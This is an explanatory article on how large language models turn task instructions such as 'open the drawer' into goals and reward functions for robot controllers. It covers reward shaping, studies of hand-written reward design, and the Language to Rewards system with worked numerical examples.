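# How language models turn task descriptions into goals and reward functions for robots

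## From a sentence to a moving robot: the parts of the system

A program moves a robot arm by sending numbers to its motors many times a second, such as joint angles, speeds or torques (turning forces). A person describes the task in words, such as "open the drawer". Roboticists connect the two with a specification, which states the task in a form that a planner or an optimiser can use. The specification may be a goal, which is a condition the finished task must satisfy, or a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to the robot's behaviour at each moment. Engineers used to write specifications by hand, and many still do. In the early 2020s, researchers began using large language models to generate them from the person's sentence, a description of the robot and at most a few worked examples.

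The language model turns the sentence into a specification, and a controller uses the specification to compute the robot's movements. Either step can fail. The model may turn "open the drawer" into a reward for touching the handle, or it may write a good reward but the controller fails to find movements that earn it. Both failures look the same to someone watching, because the drawer stays closed.

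### States, actions and total reward

The standard description of a control task is the Markov decision process. The state is the situation at one moment. For the drawer, it consists of the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position of the gripper, and how far the drawer sticks out. The action is what the controller sends to the motors next. Physics then determines the next state, sometimes with some randomness. A policy maps what the robot senses to its next action, and the reward function $R(s,a)$ gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

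The controller maximises the sum of these numbers over a stretch of time. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, define the total as

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $H$, the horizon, sets how many time steps count and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever chance enters. Because only the sum matters, a controller can accept a bad moment, such as backing the gripper away to get a finger behind the handle, if better ones follow. A common variant, which *Reward Machines* (2020) sets out, multiplies a reward that lies $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. With the discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, early reward then counts for more than late reward.

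### Goals, sparse rewards and dense rewards

"Open the drawer" reads most naturally as a goal. An engineer might write it as "the drawer sticks out by at least 15 centimetres", which is true or false of any state and lets the arm open the drawer in any way it can. The original sentence doesn't include a distance, so whoever writes the specification has to choose one, and has to pick a drawer if the desk has two.

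A goal converts into a reward function at once. Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, pay 1 in any state that belongs to the set $G$ of goal states and nothing elsewhere:

$$R_G(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reverse conversion, from a reward function to a goal, does not always work. For example, a reward function can capture "open the drawer slowly" by deducting a little for speed at every moment, but no condition on the drawer's final position can, because the instruction concerns the whole motion.

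A reward given only on success is sparse, and sparse rewards make learning slow. An untrained arm waves about and almost never catches the handle, so it receives a long run of zeros that give no information about what to change. The video game Montezuma's Revenge is an extreme case, because the player must cross several platforms and avoid a skull to reach the first key and earn any reward. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a standard learning algorithm played for 72 hours and more than 200 million frames and still scored zero.

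A dense reward also pays for progress on the way. For the drawer, one could write

$$R(s) = -\,w_1\,\lVert p_{\text{gripper}} - p_{\text{handle}} \rVert \;-\; w_2\,\lvert d - 0.15 \rvert$$

where the first term is the distance from gripper to handle, $d$ is the drawer's extension in metres, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much each term matters. Now every centimetre towards the handle raises the reward. But the author has taken on new decisions, among them the two weights and whether the gripper should go on holding the handle once the drawer is open. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, put the trade-off plainly: dense rewards are easier to learn from and significantly harder to specify.

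Adding such intermediate rewards is called reward shaping. In one form of it, the designer chooses a potential $\phi$, a number that rises as the task advances, and adds $\gamma\phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t-1})$ to the original reward at each step. The reward added for progress is taken away if that progress is undone, so the policy that was best under the original reward is guaranteed to remain best. The drawer formula above has no such guarantee.

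### From a reward to a movement

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The policy is usually a neural network whose first actions are close to random. The algorithm runs many attempts, adds up the reward in each, adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and repeats. Training is the slow part; afterwards the network computes each action quickly. If the reward changes, the policy generally has to be trained again, which used to take days for hard tasks. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) used two consumer graphics cards to train a four-legged robot to follow speed commands on flat ground within five minutes, and two humanoids in under half an hour each. The four-legged robot needed a further round of training for rough terrain.

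Model predictive control skips the training and plans while the robot moves. Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Sampling*, describe a loop in which the planner measures the current state and uses a model of the physics to improve a short sequence of actions. The robot carries out the first part of this plan while the planner starts again from the new state, with the old plan as its first guess. (The paper minimises cost, which is reward with the sign reversed.) Their simplest planner makes noisy copies of the current plan, simulates them all and keeps the best one. For the drawer, it would simulate many slightly different reaches and keep the one that brings the gripper nearest the handle. A person can edit the reward and see the motion change immediately. Because the controller plans only a second or so ahead, it can get stuck when every small change to the plan makes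 things worse over that time, even if a longer detour would succeed.

Both methods rely on a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and collide. Reinforcement learning uses it for safe, cheap practice. Predictive control uses it to make forecasts, which have to be fast; Howell and colleagues report that their simulator runs a humanoid 4,000 times faster than real time on a single processor thread. The simulator also holds exact values for quantities such as the drawer's extension, which a program can read directly. On a physical robot, a camera or another sensor would have to estimate them.

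Speed also matters because the reward often needs revising. Zakka and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning is very good at finding policies that collect reward, but that the resulting behaviour is often odd in unexpected ways, so the designer revises the reward and trains again. *MO-Playground* (2026) likewise credits fast simulation with making this cycle of training, checking and editing much easier.

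### The reward design problem

Once an engineer has invented payments for progress, a high total no longer proves that the drawer opened. Researchers therefore keep a separate task score, for example the share of attempts that end with the drawer open. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the relation between reward and score into an optimisation problem. They called the score a fitness function, because they were asking how evolution might have shaped the rewards of animals. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a system in which a language model writes reward code, adapted the problem to robots. In slightly simplified notation:

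$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; F\big(A_M(R)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, $M$ is the world in which the robot acts, $A_M(R)$ is the policy that a learning algorithm $A$ produces when it trains in $M$ on the reward $R$, and $F$ is the task score. To evaluate a candidate, the designer has to train a policy on it and then score that policy. The 2009 version also averages over a range of environments, which for the drawer might mean desks with different layouts. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses essentially the same formula and lets either a human operator or an automatic procedure provide the score.

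An agent trained directly on the score it is judged by may score lower than one trained on a different reward. Singh and colleagues tested this on a simulated creature in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of time steps it spent not hungry. Drinking did not itself add to fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, many produced fitter creatures than the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of those penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. When a reward made quenching thirst too attractive, the creature drank enough but ate too little.

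In a second experiment, described in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues hid the food in boxes and, in one version, supplied none for the first half of the creature's life. The best reward they found favoured opening boxes anyway. Creatures trained on it spent that time learning where the boxes were and how to open them, so they could eat as soon as food appeared.

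These toy worlds are small enough for near-exhaustive search, and only the logic, not the numbers, carries over to robots. The best reward depends on the learner as well as the task, and Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can perform very differently when the algorithm's settings change. So there is no single correct translation of "open the drawer" into a reward function. The formula also assumes that $F$ is given. That works for a drawer, which is open or shut, but much less well for an instruction such as "walk gracefully", where the score depends on human judgement.

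### Translating language into rewards before large language models

Researchers were turning sentences into rewards before today's language models existed. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) objected to the usual practice of mapping a command to a fixed sequence of actions, because such a sequence often fits only one situation. Their system learned from demonstrations to map commands to reward functions, which worked in new environments and on a robot with a different set of actions. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) similarly separates the reward model, which recognises what should be done, from the policy, which learns how to do it.

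In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) tested this argument in simulated houses. For "go to the fruit bowl", a reward can be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in any house, while the route differs from one house to the next. They inferred rewards from ten demonstrations of each task, with 1,413 tasks and 76 house layouts in total. The learned rewards transferred to unfamiliar houses, where policies learned directly from language did poorly. However, the commands came from a fixed grammar, and training required complete knowledge of how each environment worked.

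Researchers used crowd workers to collect real human phrasing. Williams and colleagues collected 2,037 usable commands for 23 tasks with rooms, chairs and blocks, and trained a parser to turn each command into a logical formula for its goal states. Goyal and colleagues gathered 6,870 descriptions of short clips from Montezuma's Revenge, trained a network to predict whether a sequence of actions matched an instruction, and used its output as a shaping reward. Across 15 tasks, agents trained with this language reward completed 1,529 episodes on average in a fixed amount of training, compared with 903 without it. They learned faster on 11 tasks and slower on one.

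Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, tested the drawer task on a real robot arm at a desk. They had 3,000 recorded episodes of robot behaviour, much of it clumsy, and paid crowd workers for 6,000 descriptions. From these they trained a classifier that takes a first image, a later image and a sentence, and estimates whether the change between the images fulfils the sentence. Model predictive control then searched for actions that would score well, using a learned video-prediction model instead of a physics simulator. The arm succeeded in nine of ten attempts at "open the left drawer" and four of ten at "open the right drawer". The training data included image pairs in reverse order, labelled as failures, so that the classifier would not count closing a drawer as opening it. Without those pairs,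 the arm succeeded in three of ten attempts with the left drawer and none with the right.

In their simulated tests, success fell from 56% to 46% when volunteers rephrased the commands. The system's sentence encoder had already learned from general text. When the researchers trained the same architecture from scratch, success fell from 40% to 21%, so knowledge of language from outside robotics evidently helped. The simulated drawer is still used as a benchmark, and *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (2026) tests on it with variants of "open drawer" such as "pull container".

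The datasets differed greatly in size, but each system needed its own labelled examples or demonstrations, and what it learned applied to only one kind of environment. A classifier trained on examples from that desk, for instance, could not interpret a command about a four-legged robot.

### Where a language model can enter

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such models can write program code. They are also capable of in-context learning, which means they can take on a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt (the text they receive as input) without any change to their weights. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a small number. Yu and colleagues were not surprised that a model trained on general text cannot produce a reward for a particular robot unaided, so they put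 a page of necessary facts about the robot in the prompt instead of running a labelling campaign.

A language model can be used at three points in a robot system. One is choosing among ready-made skills. The model receives a list of functions, such as "grasp" and "pull", and writes a plan or a short program that calls them. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) describe many such systems in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*. The more recent ones repair their programs after failures and save the programs that work. If somebody has already built a good pulling skill, this is probably the easiest way to open a drawer. In its basic form, though, the approach cannot produce a motion that the skill library lacks.

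A model can also output motor commands directly. Yu and colleagues argued in 2023 that ordinary language models are poorly suited to this because motor commands depend on the hardware and rarely appear in text. Vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a sentence and output motor commands, address this shortage by training on recordings of robots. The skills they learn are stored in the network's weights, and Jena and colleagues stress that nobody can edit or audit them there after training.

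Writing the specification lies between these two. The language model describes what should be true of the drawer, as a goal or a reward function, and an optimiser works out the motion. This suits human instructions, which tend to describe outcomes; Yu and colleagues contrast "robot standing up" with "applying 15 Nm to hip motor". A person can also read and correct the specification, for instance by changing 0.15 to 0.30 to make the drawer open wider. But the system depends on its optimiser, because even with a good reward function, reinforcement learning or predictive control must still find a motion that scores well. The reward can refer only to quantities that the simulator or the sensors supply.

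## Why writing a reward function by hand takes expertise

A reward function for a robot may be only a dozen lines of code, but its designer has to choose which quantities to measure, how to weight them, and how much to reward progress. The designer also has to anticipate what a learning algorithm will do with the result. A mistake in any of these can lead the robot to earn a high total reward while doing the wrong thing, and the designer often finds out only after training.

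### Choosing quantities and weighing them

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian et al., 2026) gives the example of a humanoid pushing a heavy package to a target. The robot must walk to the package, keep its balance, make contact and push smoothly, and the reward function has to score all of this with a single number. If it gives too much weight to the package reaching the target, the robot may learn to throw the package. On four humanoid tasks, including this one, policies trained on the benchmark's hand-written rewards mostly failed.

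A reward function gives zero weight to any quantity its designer leaves out. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a car rewarded for progress towards its destination may learn to accelerate violently if the reward ignores passengers' comfort. Counting something twice also distorts the total. For example, if there are separate penalties for collisions and repair bills, the car is penalized twice for the same dent.

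To check the weights in published driving rewards, Knox and colleagues compared the total reward a car would earn by staying parked with the total it would earn by driving well until it crashed halfway to its destination. Nine papers gave enough detail for the calculation, and in seven of them the drive that ended in a crash earned more.

A second check finds the crash rate at which driving becomes no better than staying parked. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip and $p$ is the probability of arriving safely, the break-even point satisfies

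$$p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}) = G(\text{parked})$$

Suppose a reward function gives a car 100 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for crashing. The break-even crash probability $p$ is then one half, so a car that crashes on every second trip scores as well as one that stays parked. To lower the break-even point to one crash in 100,000 trips, the author would have to set the penalty at about 10 million, a number few people would arrive at by intuition.

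None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Under the strictest one, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety is the wrong standard. Small penalties can help early in training, when the car crashes constantly and a large penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its proper value. Ma and colleagues later found a similar weakness in robot rewards, where people chose the relevant variables well but combined them poorly.

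### Paying for progress

Suppose a gripper has to pick up a block and put it in a bin. Delivering the block gives a reward of +10 and ends the attempt. Because that reward is sparse, the designer adds +1 for every grasp. An attempt lasts at most 100 time steps. Grasping and dropping the block take one step each, and carrying it to the bin takes ten.

Suppose a gripper receives 1 point for each grasp and 10 for delivering the block. Grasping once and delivering scores 11, while grasping and dropping the block 50 times scores 50 without a delivery. The highest-scoring plan is to grasp 45 times and deliver just before time runs out, for a total of 55. Raising the delivery reward to 100 only partly fixes the problem, because delivering at once now scores 101, well above 50, but grasping 45 times before delivering scores 145.

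Hand-written rewards can encourage behaviour the designer did not want. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot whose accumulated bonuses for getting the ball can outweigh its reward for scoring.

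Rewarding only the first grasp would stop the loop, but a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour scores best, as Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Here it would favour grasping the block over sliding it into the bin, even if sliding were quicker. Repeated bonuses were also a common fault in the paper's audit of rewards written by a language model.

### Potential-based shaping

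Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping based on a potential $\Phi$ leaves the best policy unchanged. The bonus for moving from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$ is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The proof amounts to adding up these bonuses over an attempt of $T$ steps, with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

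Step $t$ adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$, and the next step subtracts the same amount. In this telescoping sum, everything cancels except the first and last terms. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The robot's actions don't affect where it starts, so the bonuses shift every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. In a task with no end, a discount factor below 1 shrinks the last term toward zero, as long as the potential stays within fixed limits.

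Klassen gives the proof one action at a time. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the most reward the robot can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Shaping lowers this value by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in that state, so the best action stays the same. The argument also covers policies that are close to the best.

For the gripper, let $\Phi$ be 1 while it holds the block and 0 otherwise, including after delivery. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a grasp now earns 1, a drop costs 1, and delivery earns 10 − 1 = 9. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a grasp earns 0.99 and a drop one step later costs 1, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so the two still cancel. The totals come out as follows:

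| Behaviour | +1 per grasp, $\gamma=1$ | Potential, $\gamma=1$ | +1 per grasp, $\gamma=0.99$ | Potential, $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp once, deliver | 11 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Grasp and drop 50 times | 50 | 0 | 31.9 | 0 |
| Grasp 45 times, then deliver | 55 | 10 | 33.6 | 3.7 |

The two potential columns match what the gripper would earn from the delivery reward alone. Without discounting, prompt and late delivery tie because the delivery reward is the same whenever the block arrives. The designer also has to set the potential to zero when time runs out, or a gripper still holding the block keeps a point for it.

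Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of change to the reward, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, can make a worse policy come out best in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the world works. For the case without discounting, the slides from Brown University give the intuition that the bonuses around any loop of states must add up to zero.

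Designers often ignore this result. Of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly used rewards or penalties to encourage progress or good habits, such as a penalty for changing lanes or a reward for steering straight. The lane-change penalty discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight papers that the researchers studied closely from this group separated these shaping terms from the true reward or discussed a guarantee of this kind.

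### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, because it holds for any potential, including one that is zero everywhere and one that rises as the gripper moves away from the block. The ideal potential for each state is the most reward the robot can obtain from that state onwards. This potential would make learning easy, but knowing it for every state would mean having already solved the task.

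In practice the designer has to estimate the potential. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent crossed a grid in which each move earned a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time. Their estimate was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which roughly predicts the reward still to come. In another experiment, the agent had to collect flags in order, and they based the estimate on the number of flags it had already collected. Such estimates are easy on a grid but much less obvious for a robot hand that has to turn a pen between its fingers. Taylor, Harutyunyan and Bowling see the need for a well-defined potential as the method's main limitation.

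Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several of them, shaping produces exactly the same updates as starting those estimates at the potential instead of at their usual values. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which the learner has to correct if it is bad.

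The theorem also guarantees that the original reward's best policy stays the best, even if that reward is wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests the reference rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a standard set of simulated humanoid tasks. Scripted robots that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place scored at least 75% on these rewards.

### How experts go about it

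Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error on their most recent reward function. Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% considered their rewards suboptimal, but that figure does not fit 24 respondents, since 21 would be 87.5% and 22 would be 92%. In the survey's closest question, practitioners were asked whether they had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and four answered no.

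The researchers then tested whether a good reward function still works well when the learner changes. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty creature, in which a reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on each of 5,196 such functions ten times and again scored them by the time spent not hungry.

Changing the discount factor or the learning rate (how strongly each new experience changes the learner's estimates) almost completely changed how the reward functions ranked. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward function produced about 94,000 well-fed steps during training with a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 with 0.99. Some of this is unsurprising, because the discount factor also affects which behaviour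 earns the most.

Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues took 107 reward functions that people had written by hand and ran each with four learning algorithms. Five of the six pairwise correlations between algorithms fell between −0.08 and 0.13, and the highest was 0.25. With only 107 functions the estimates are rough, but they give little reason to expect a reward function that works with one algorithm to work with another.

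Finally, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The designers of the ten best agents would earn a $10 bonus. In 53% of cases, the submitted reward did not encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, an agent that maximised the reward ate less than it could have. Of the submitted rewards, 83% worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

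The researchers traced many of these errors to participants rating how good each state was and using the ratings as rewards, which 83% of them did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. One participant judged it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, and gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. The +1 for each grasp comes from the same reasoning, since holding the block is better than not holding it.

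Nearly all the participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it. Among the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This comparison ignores which algorithm each participant had chosen, so it shows that the rewards transferred poorly between algorithms, but not necessarily that the participants chose badly. These results come from one small grid world. A robot's reward usually has more terms and a longer horizon, which probably makes it harder to write.

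### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) assumes that designers will make mistakes and changes how the robot interprets the reward they write. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. Suppose the designer who wrote "+1 per grasp" had in mind a gripper that cannot let go until it is over the bin. With that gripper, rewarding every grasp and rewarding only the first lead to identical behaviour, so the robot cannot tell from the written reward which of the two the designer wanted.

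The method describes a trajectory $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum $w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)$. It then models a designer who usually, but not always, writes weights $\tilde{w}$ that lead to good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde{M}$:

$$P(\tilde{w}\mid w^*,\tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\Big)$$

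The average is over the trajectories the robot would follow in $\tilde{M}$ if it optimised the written weights, and $\beta$ represents how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$, given what the designer wrote. The robot samples likely weights and chooses a route that does well even under the least favourable of them.

In the experiment, a simulated designer wrote a reward for a map of dirt and grass, and the robot then had to cross maps that also contained lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava. A robot using inverse reward design mostly avoided the lava, because the training map gave no evidence about whether lava was good or bad. It did so even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor values for each square. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt,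 grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

Such caution would make the robot avoid even an unexpected pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. The method also needs features whose weighted sum can express the true reward, and it has to solve planning problems just to interpret the reward.

The experiment by Booth and colleagues supports the 2017 model's basic assumption, because many people wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others. But their errors followed a pattern, and the model does not account for designers who forget that rewards add up over time.

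In later work, the designer takes a more active part. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward for each environment, and the system combines them into an estimate of the true reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a search for environments in which the current reward leads to bad behaviour, so that the designer can revise the reward. For example, the search found a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the autonomous car crashed. Ranking environments by how difficult they looked was less effective.

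### Demonstrations, comparisons and weight search

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, choosing one under which the demonstrated behaviour scores well. This avoids writing a formula by hand, but someone still has to perform the task competently, because the classical methods assume that the demonstrations are close to the best possible. The work also grows with the number of tasks. Fu and colleagues needed more than 14,000 demonstrations for their simulated houses.

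Preference learning requires less skill. A person watches two attempts and picks the better one, and a neural network learns a reward that agrees with the choices. Each choice carries little information, so the person has to make many. Researchers have used vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, to make the comparisons instead, but Lee and colleagues think the resulting feedback is often too sparse to guide fine movements. They add that rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons tend to be large networks that slow parallel simulation and are hard to correct when the robot does the wrong thing.

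People can also use comparisons to check an existing reward function. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The score is only as reliable as the person's stated preferences.

Automated search keeps the expert's formula and uses a computer to tune the numbers in it. The main drawback is having to train a policy for every candidate. A formula with five weights and five possible values for each has 3,125 variants. At five minutes per training run, within the range Booth and colleagues report for neural networks in their grid world, trying them all would take one machine 11 days. At half an hour per run, closer to what a simulated humanoid needs, it would take 65 days. Evolutionary methods need fewer runs because they concentrate on variants of the best candidates so far. They still need a task score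 to rank the candidates, and a person still has to decide which terms the formula contains.

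## Filling in a reward template: the Language to Rewards system

In Language to Rewards, a system from Google DeepMind, engineers make most of the choices behind a reward function once for each robot, and a language model fills in the rest for each instruction. Yu and colleagues released a preprint describing the system in June 2023 and presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning that November. Ma and colleagues later compared Eureka with it. The experiments used GPT-4, so the success rates below show what a language model of early 2023 could do.

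### Why a reward and not motor commands

A language model can describe in some detail how a robot dog would stand on its hind legs, with the torso upright over the back feet and the front legs hanging loosely. It has much less basis for choosing the twelve joint angles that hold the pose. Yu and colleagues designed their system around this difference, using a reward to connect the description to the joint angles.

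Three years later, the premise still mostly held. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had newer language models directly control a simulated arm in kitchen tasks, and the models completed between 0% and 5.5% of them. No model got a simulated humanoid up from the floor. The models did much better when they supervised a pre-trained policy. Direct control was improving from one model generation to the next, though unevenly.

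Language models can also be too slow to control a robot directly. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling their legged robots in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers had to pause the simulator between commands. A reward function avoids this problem because the language model writes it once per instruction and the optimiser controls the robot from then on.

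### The reward as a sum of penalties

Every reward in the system has the same form:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_{i=0}^{M} w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each term $i$ covers one thing the robot should achieve. The residual $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from this goal and is zero when the robot achieves it. The parameter $\psi_i$ holds the target, such as a desired height. The norm $n_i$ turns the residual into a penalty that is smallest when the residual is zero. In the experiments, it squares the residual. The weight $w_i$ sets how much the penalty counts. Because of the minus sign, the best possible reward at any moment is zero.

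Suppose the robot dog's torso is 0.30 metres above the ground and the target is 0.65. The residual is −0.35, its square is about 0.12, and the default weight for torso height is 1, so this term adds −0.12 to the reward. The penalty shrinks as the torso rises toward the target.

The form comes from MuJoCo MPC, a predictive controller that Howell and colleagues released in December 2022. The norms must be smooth enough to differentiate twice, because one of the controller's planners uses the slope and curvature of the reward to improve a plan. Yu and colleagues used that planner for the robot dog, where it gives smoother and more accurate movements. They used a simpler planner for the arm, which tries random variations of a plan and works better when contact with an object makes the reward change abruptly.

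To compensate for the controller's short planning horizon, Howell and colleagues had also proposed having a higher-level agent set the cost function and keep track of the longer task. This agent could act far less often than the controller. In Language to Rewards, the language model and the user fill this role together.

The engineers wrote a fixed set of residuals for each robot. The robot dog has eleven, including torso height, forward speed and the position of each foot. The arm has five, including the distance between two objects and how far a joint has opened. The engineers also chose default weights that make the terms roughly equal in size. In practice, the language model chooses only which terms to use and what their targets are. The paper describes it as adjusting the weights too, but none of the functions in its prompts takes a weight as an input. Keeping the weights fixed avoids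 the mistakes that people often make when setting them, but only as long as the engineers' defaults suit the task.

### From the sentence to the code

The language model runs twice, with a different prompt each time. In the first run, which Yu and colleagues call the motion descriptor, it expands the instruction into a fuller description by completing a template. The first sentence of the arm's template specifies which of eight places the palm should move close to, such as the apple, the drawer handle or a rest position. The next sentence names two objects that should be close to each other. Optional lines cover rotating or lifting an object and opening or closing the drawer or the faucet. The robot dog's template has blanks for the torso's angle, height, direction and speed. Its optional lines describe each foot, including how often it steps and what share of the time it spends in the air.

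A list of rules follows the template. Some specify the format, and others supply facts, such as that the robot dog's torso is about 0.3 metres high when it stands on four feet and about 0.65 metres when it stands on two. Another rule is that the model should assume the robot can do anything, so it will describe an impossible movement as readily as an easy one, and the problem will appear only when the controller tries to carry out the movement. The prompt contains no worked examples.

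In the second run, the reward coder turns the description into a short program. Its prompt lists the functions the program may call and gives one example response. The prompt's other rules include that the model must not invent functions and should guess when it is unsure of a value. In the example for the robot arm, the palm moves to an apple, the apple moves to a bowl, and the bowl tilts by 30 degrees and rises to one metre. This behaviour is unlikely to be wanted in practice, but it shows the form of an answer. The model has to work out which functions and numbers suit a new task.

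In an example on Yu and colleagues' project website, the model adds several details that the user did not specify. The user mentions that it is late in the afternoon and asks the robot dog to head towards the sunset. The resulting code sets the direction to west and the forward speed to half a metre per second. It also makes diagonally opposite feet step together, which is a trot.

In an August 2023 blog post, Yu and colleagues said they also used the intermediate description because users can check it more easily than code. Ideally, they would have let the model write the whole reward function, but models at the time had difficulty writing a correct one from scratch, and users would have needed to understand the code to give useful corrections.

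### Opening the drawer, with numbers

For "open the drawer", the system wrote two reward terms:

```
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")
set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)
```

The distance term penalises the gap between the palm and the handle. The drawer term penalises the drawer for being less than fully open, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). With the default weights of 5 and 10, the reward is

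$$R = -5\,d^2 - 10\,(1-q)^2$$

where $d$ is the distance from palm to handle in metres and $q$ is how far the drawer has opened. Suppose the hand starts 40 centimetres from the handle of a closed drawer. The table compares this reward with one that contains only the drawer term, and assumes for simplicity that the palm can reach the handle exactly.

| Situation | Drawer term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|
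| Hand 40 cm away, drawer closed (start) | −10 | −10.8 |
| Hand 50 cm away, drawer closed | −10 | −11.25 |
| Hand 30 cm away, drawer closed | −10 | −10.45 |
| Hand at handle, drawer closed | −10 | −10 |
| Hand at handle, drawer one-tenth open | −8.1 | −8.1 |
| Hand at handle, drawer fully open | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that the controller plans just far enough ahead for the hand to move 20 centimetres. With only the drawer term, every plan it can simulate leaves the drawer closed and scores −10 at every moment, so the controller has no basis for moving the hand towards the handle. The drawer term is dense, since it increases with each centimetre of opening, but it gives no more guidance than a sparse reward when the hand is 40 centimetres away.

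The distance term guides the planner because plans that bring the hand closer to the handle now score higher. Once the hand reaches the handle, some of the simulated finger movements will catch it and shift the drawer, which raises the reward further. The optimiser has to find gripping and pulling itself, since the code doesn't specify either. The handle moves with the drawer, so the hand can stay on it without losing reward from the distance term.

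Yu and colleagues also tested a version without the motion descriptor, in which the model wrote code directly from the instruction. For the drawer task, this version often left out the distance term and rewarded only opening the drawer. Both of its published samples for "turn on the faucet" also leave out the distance term.

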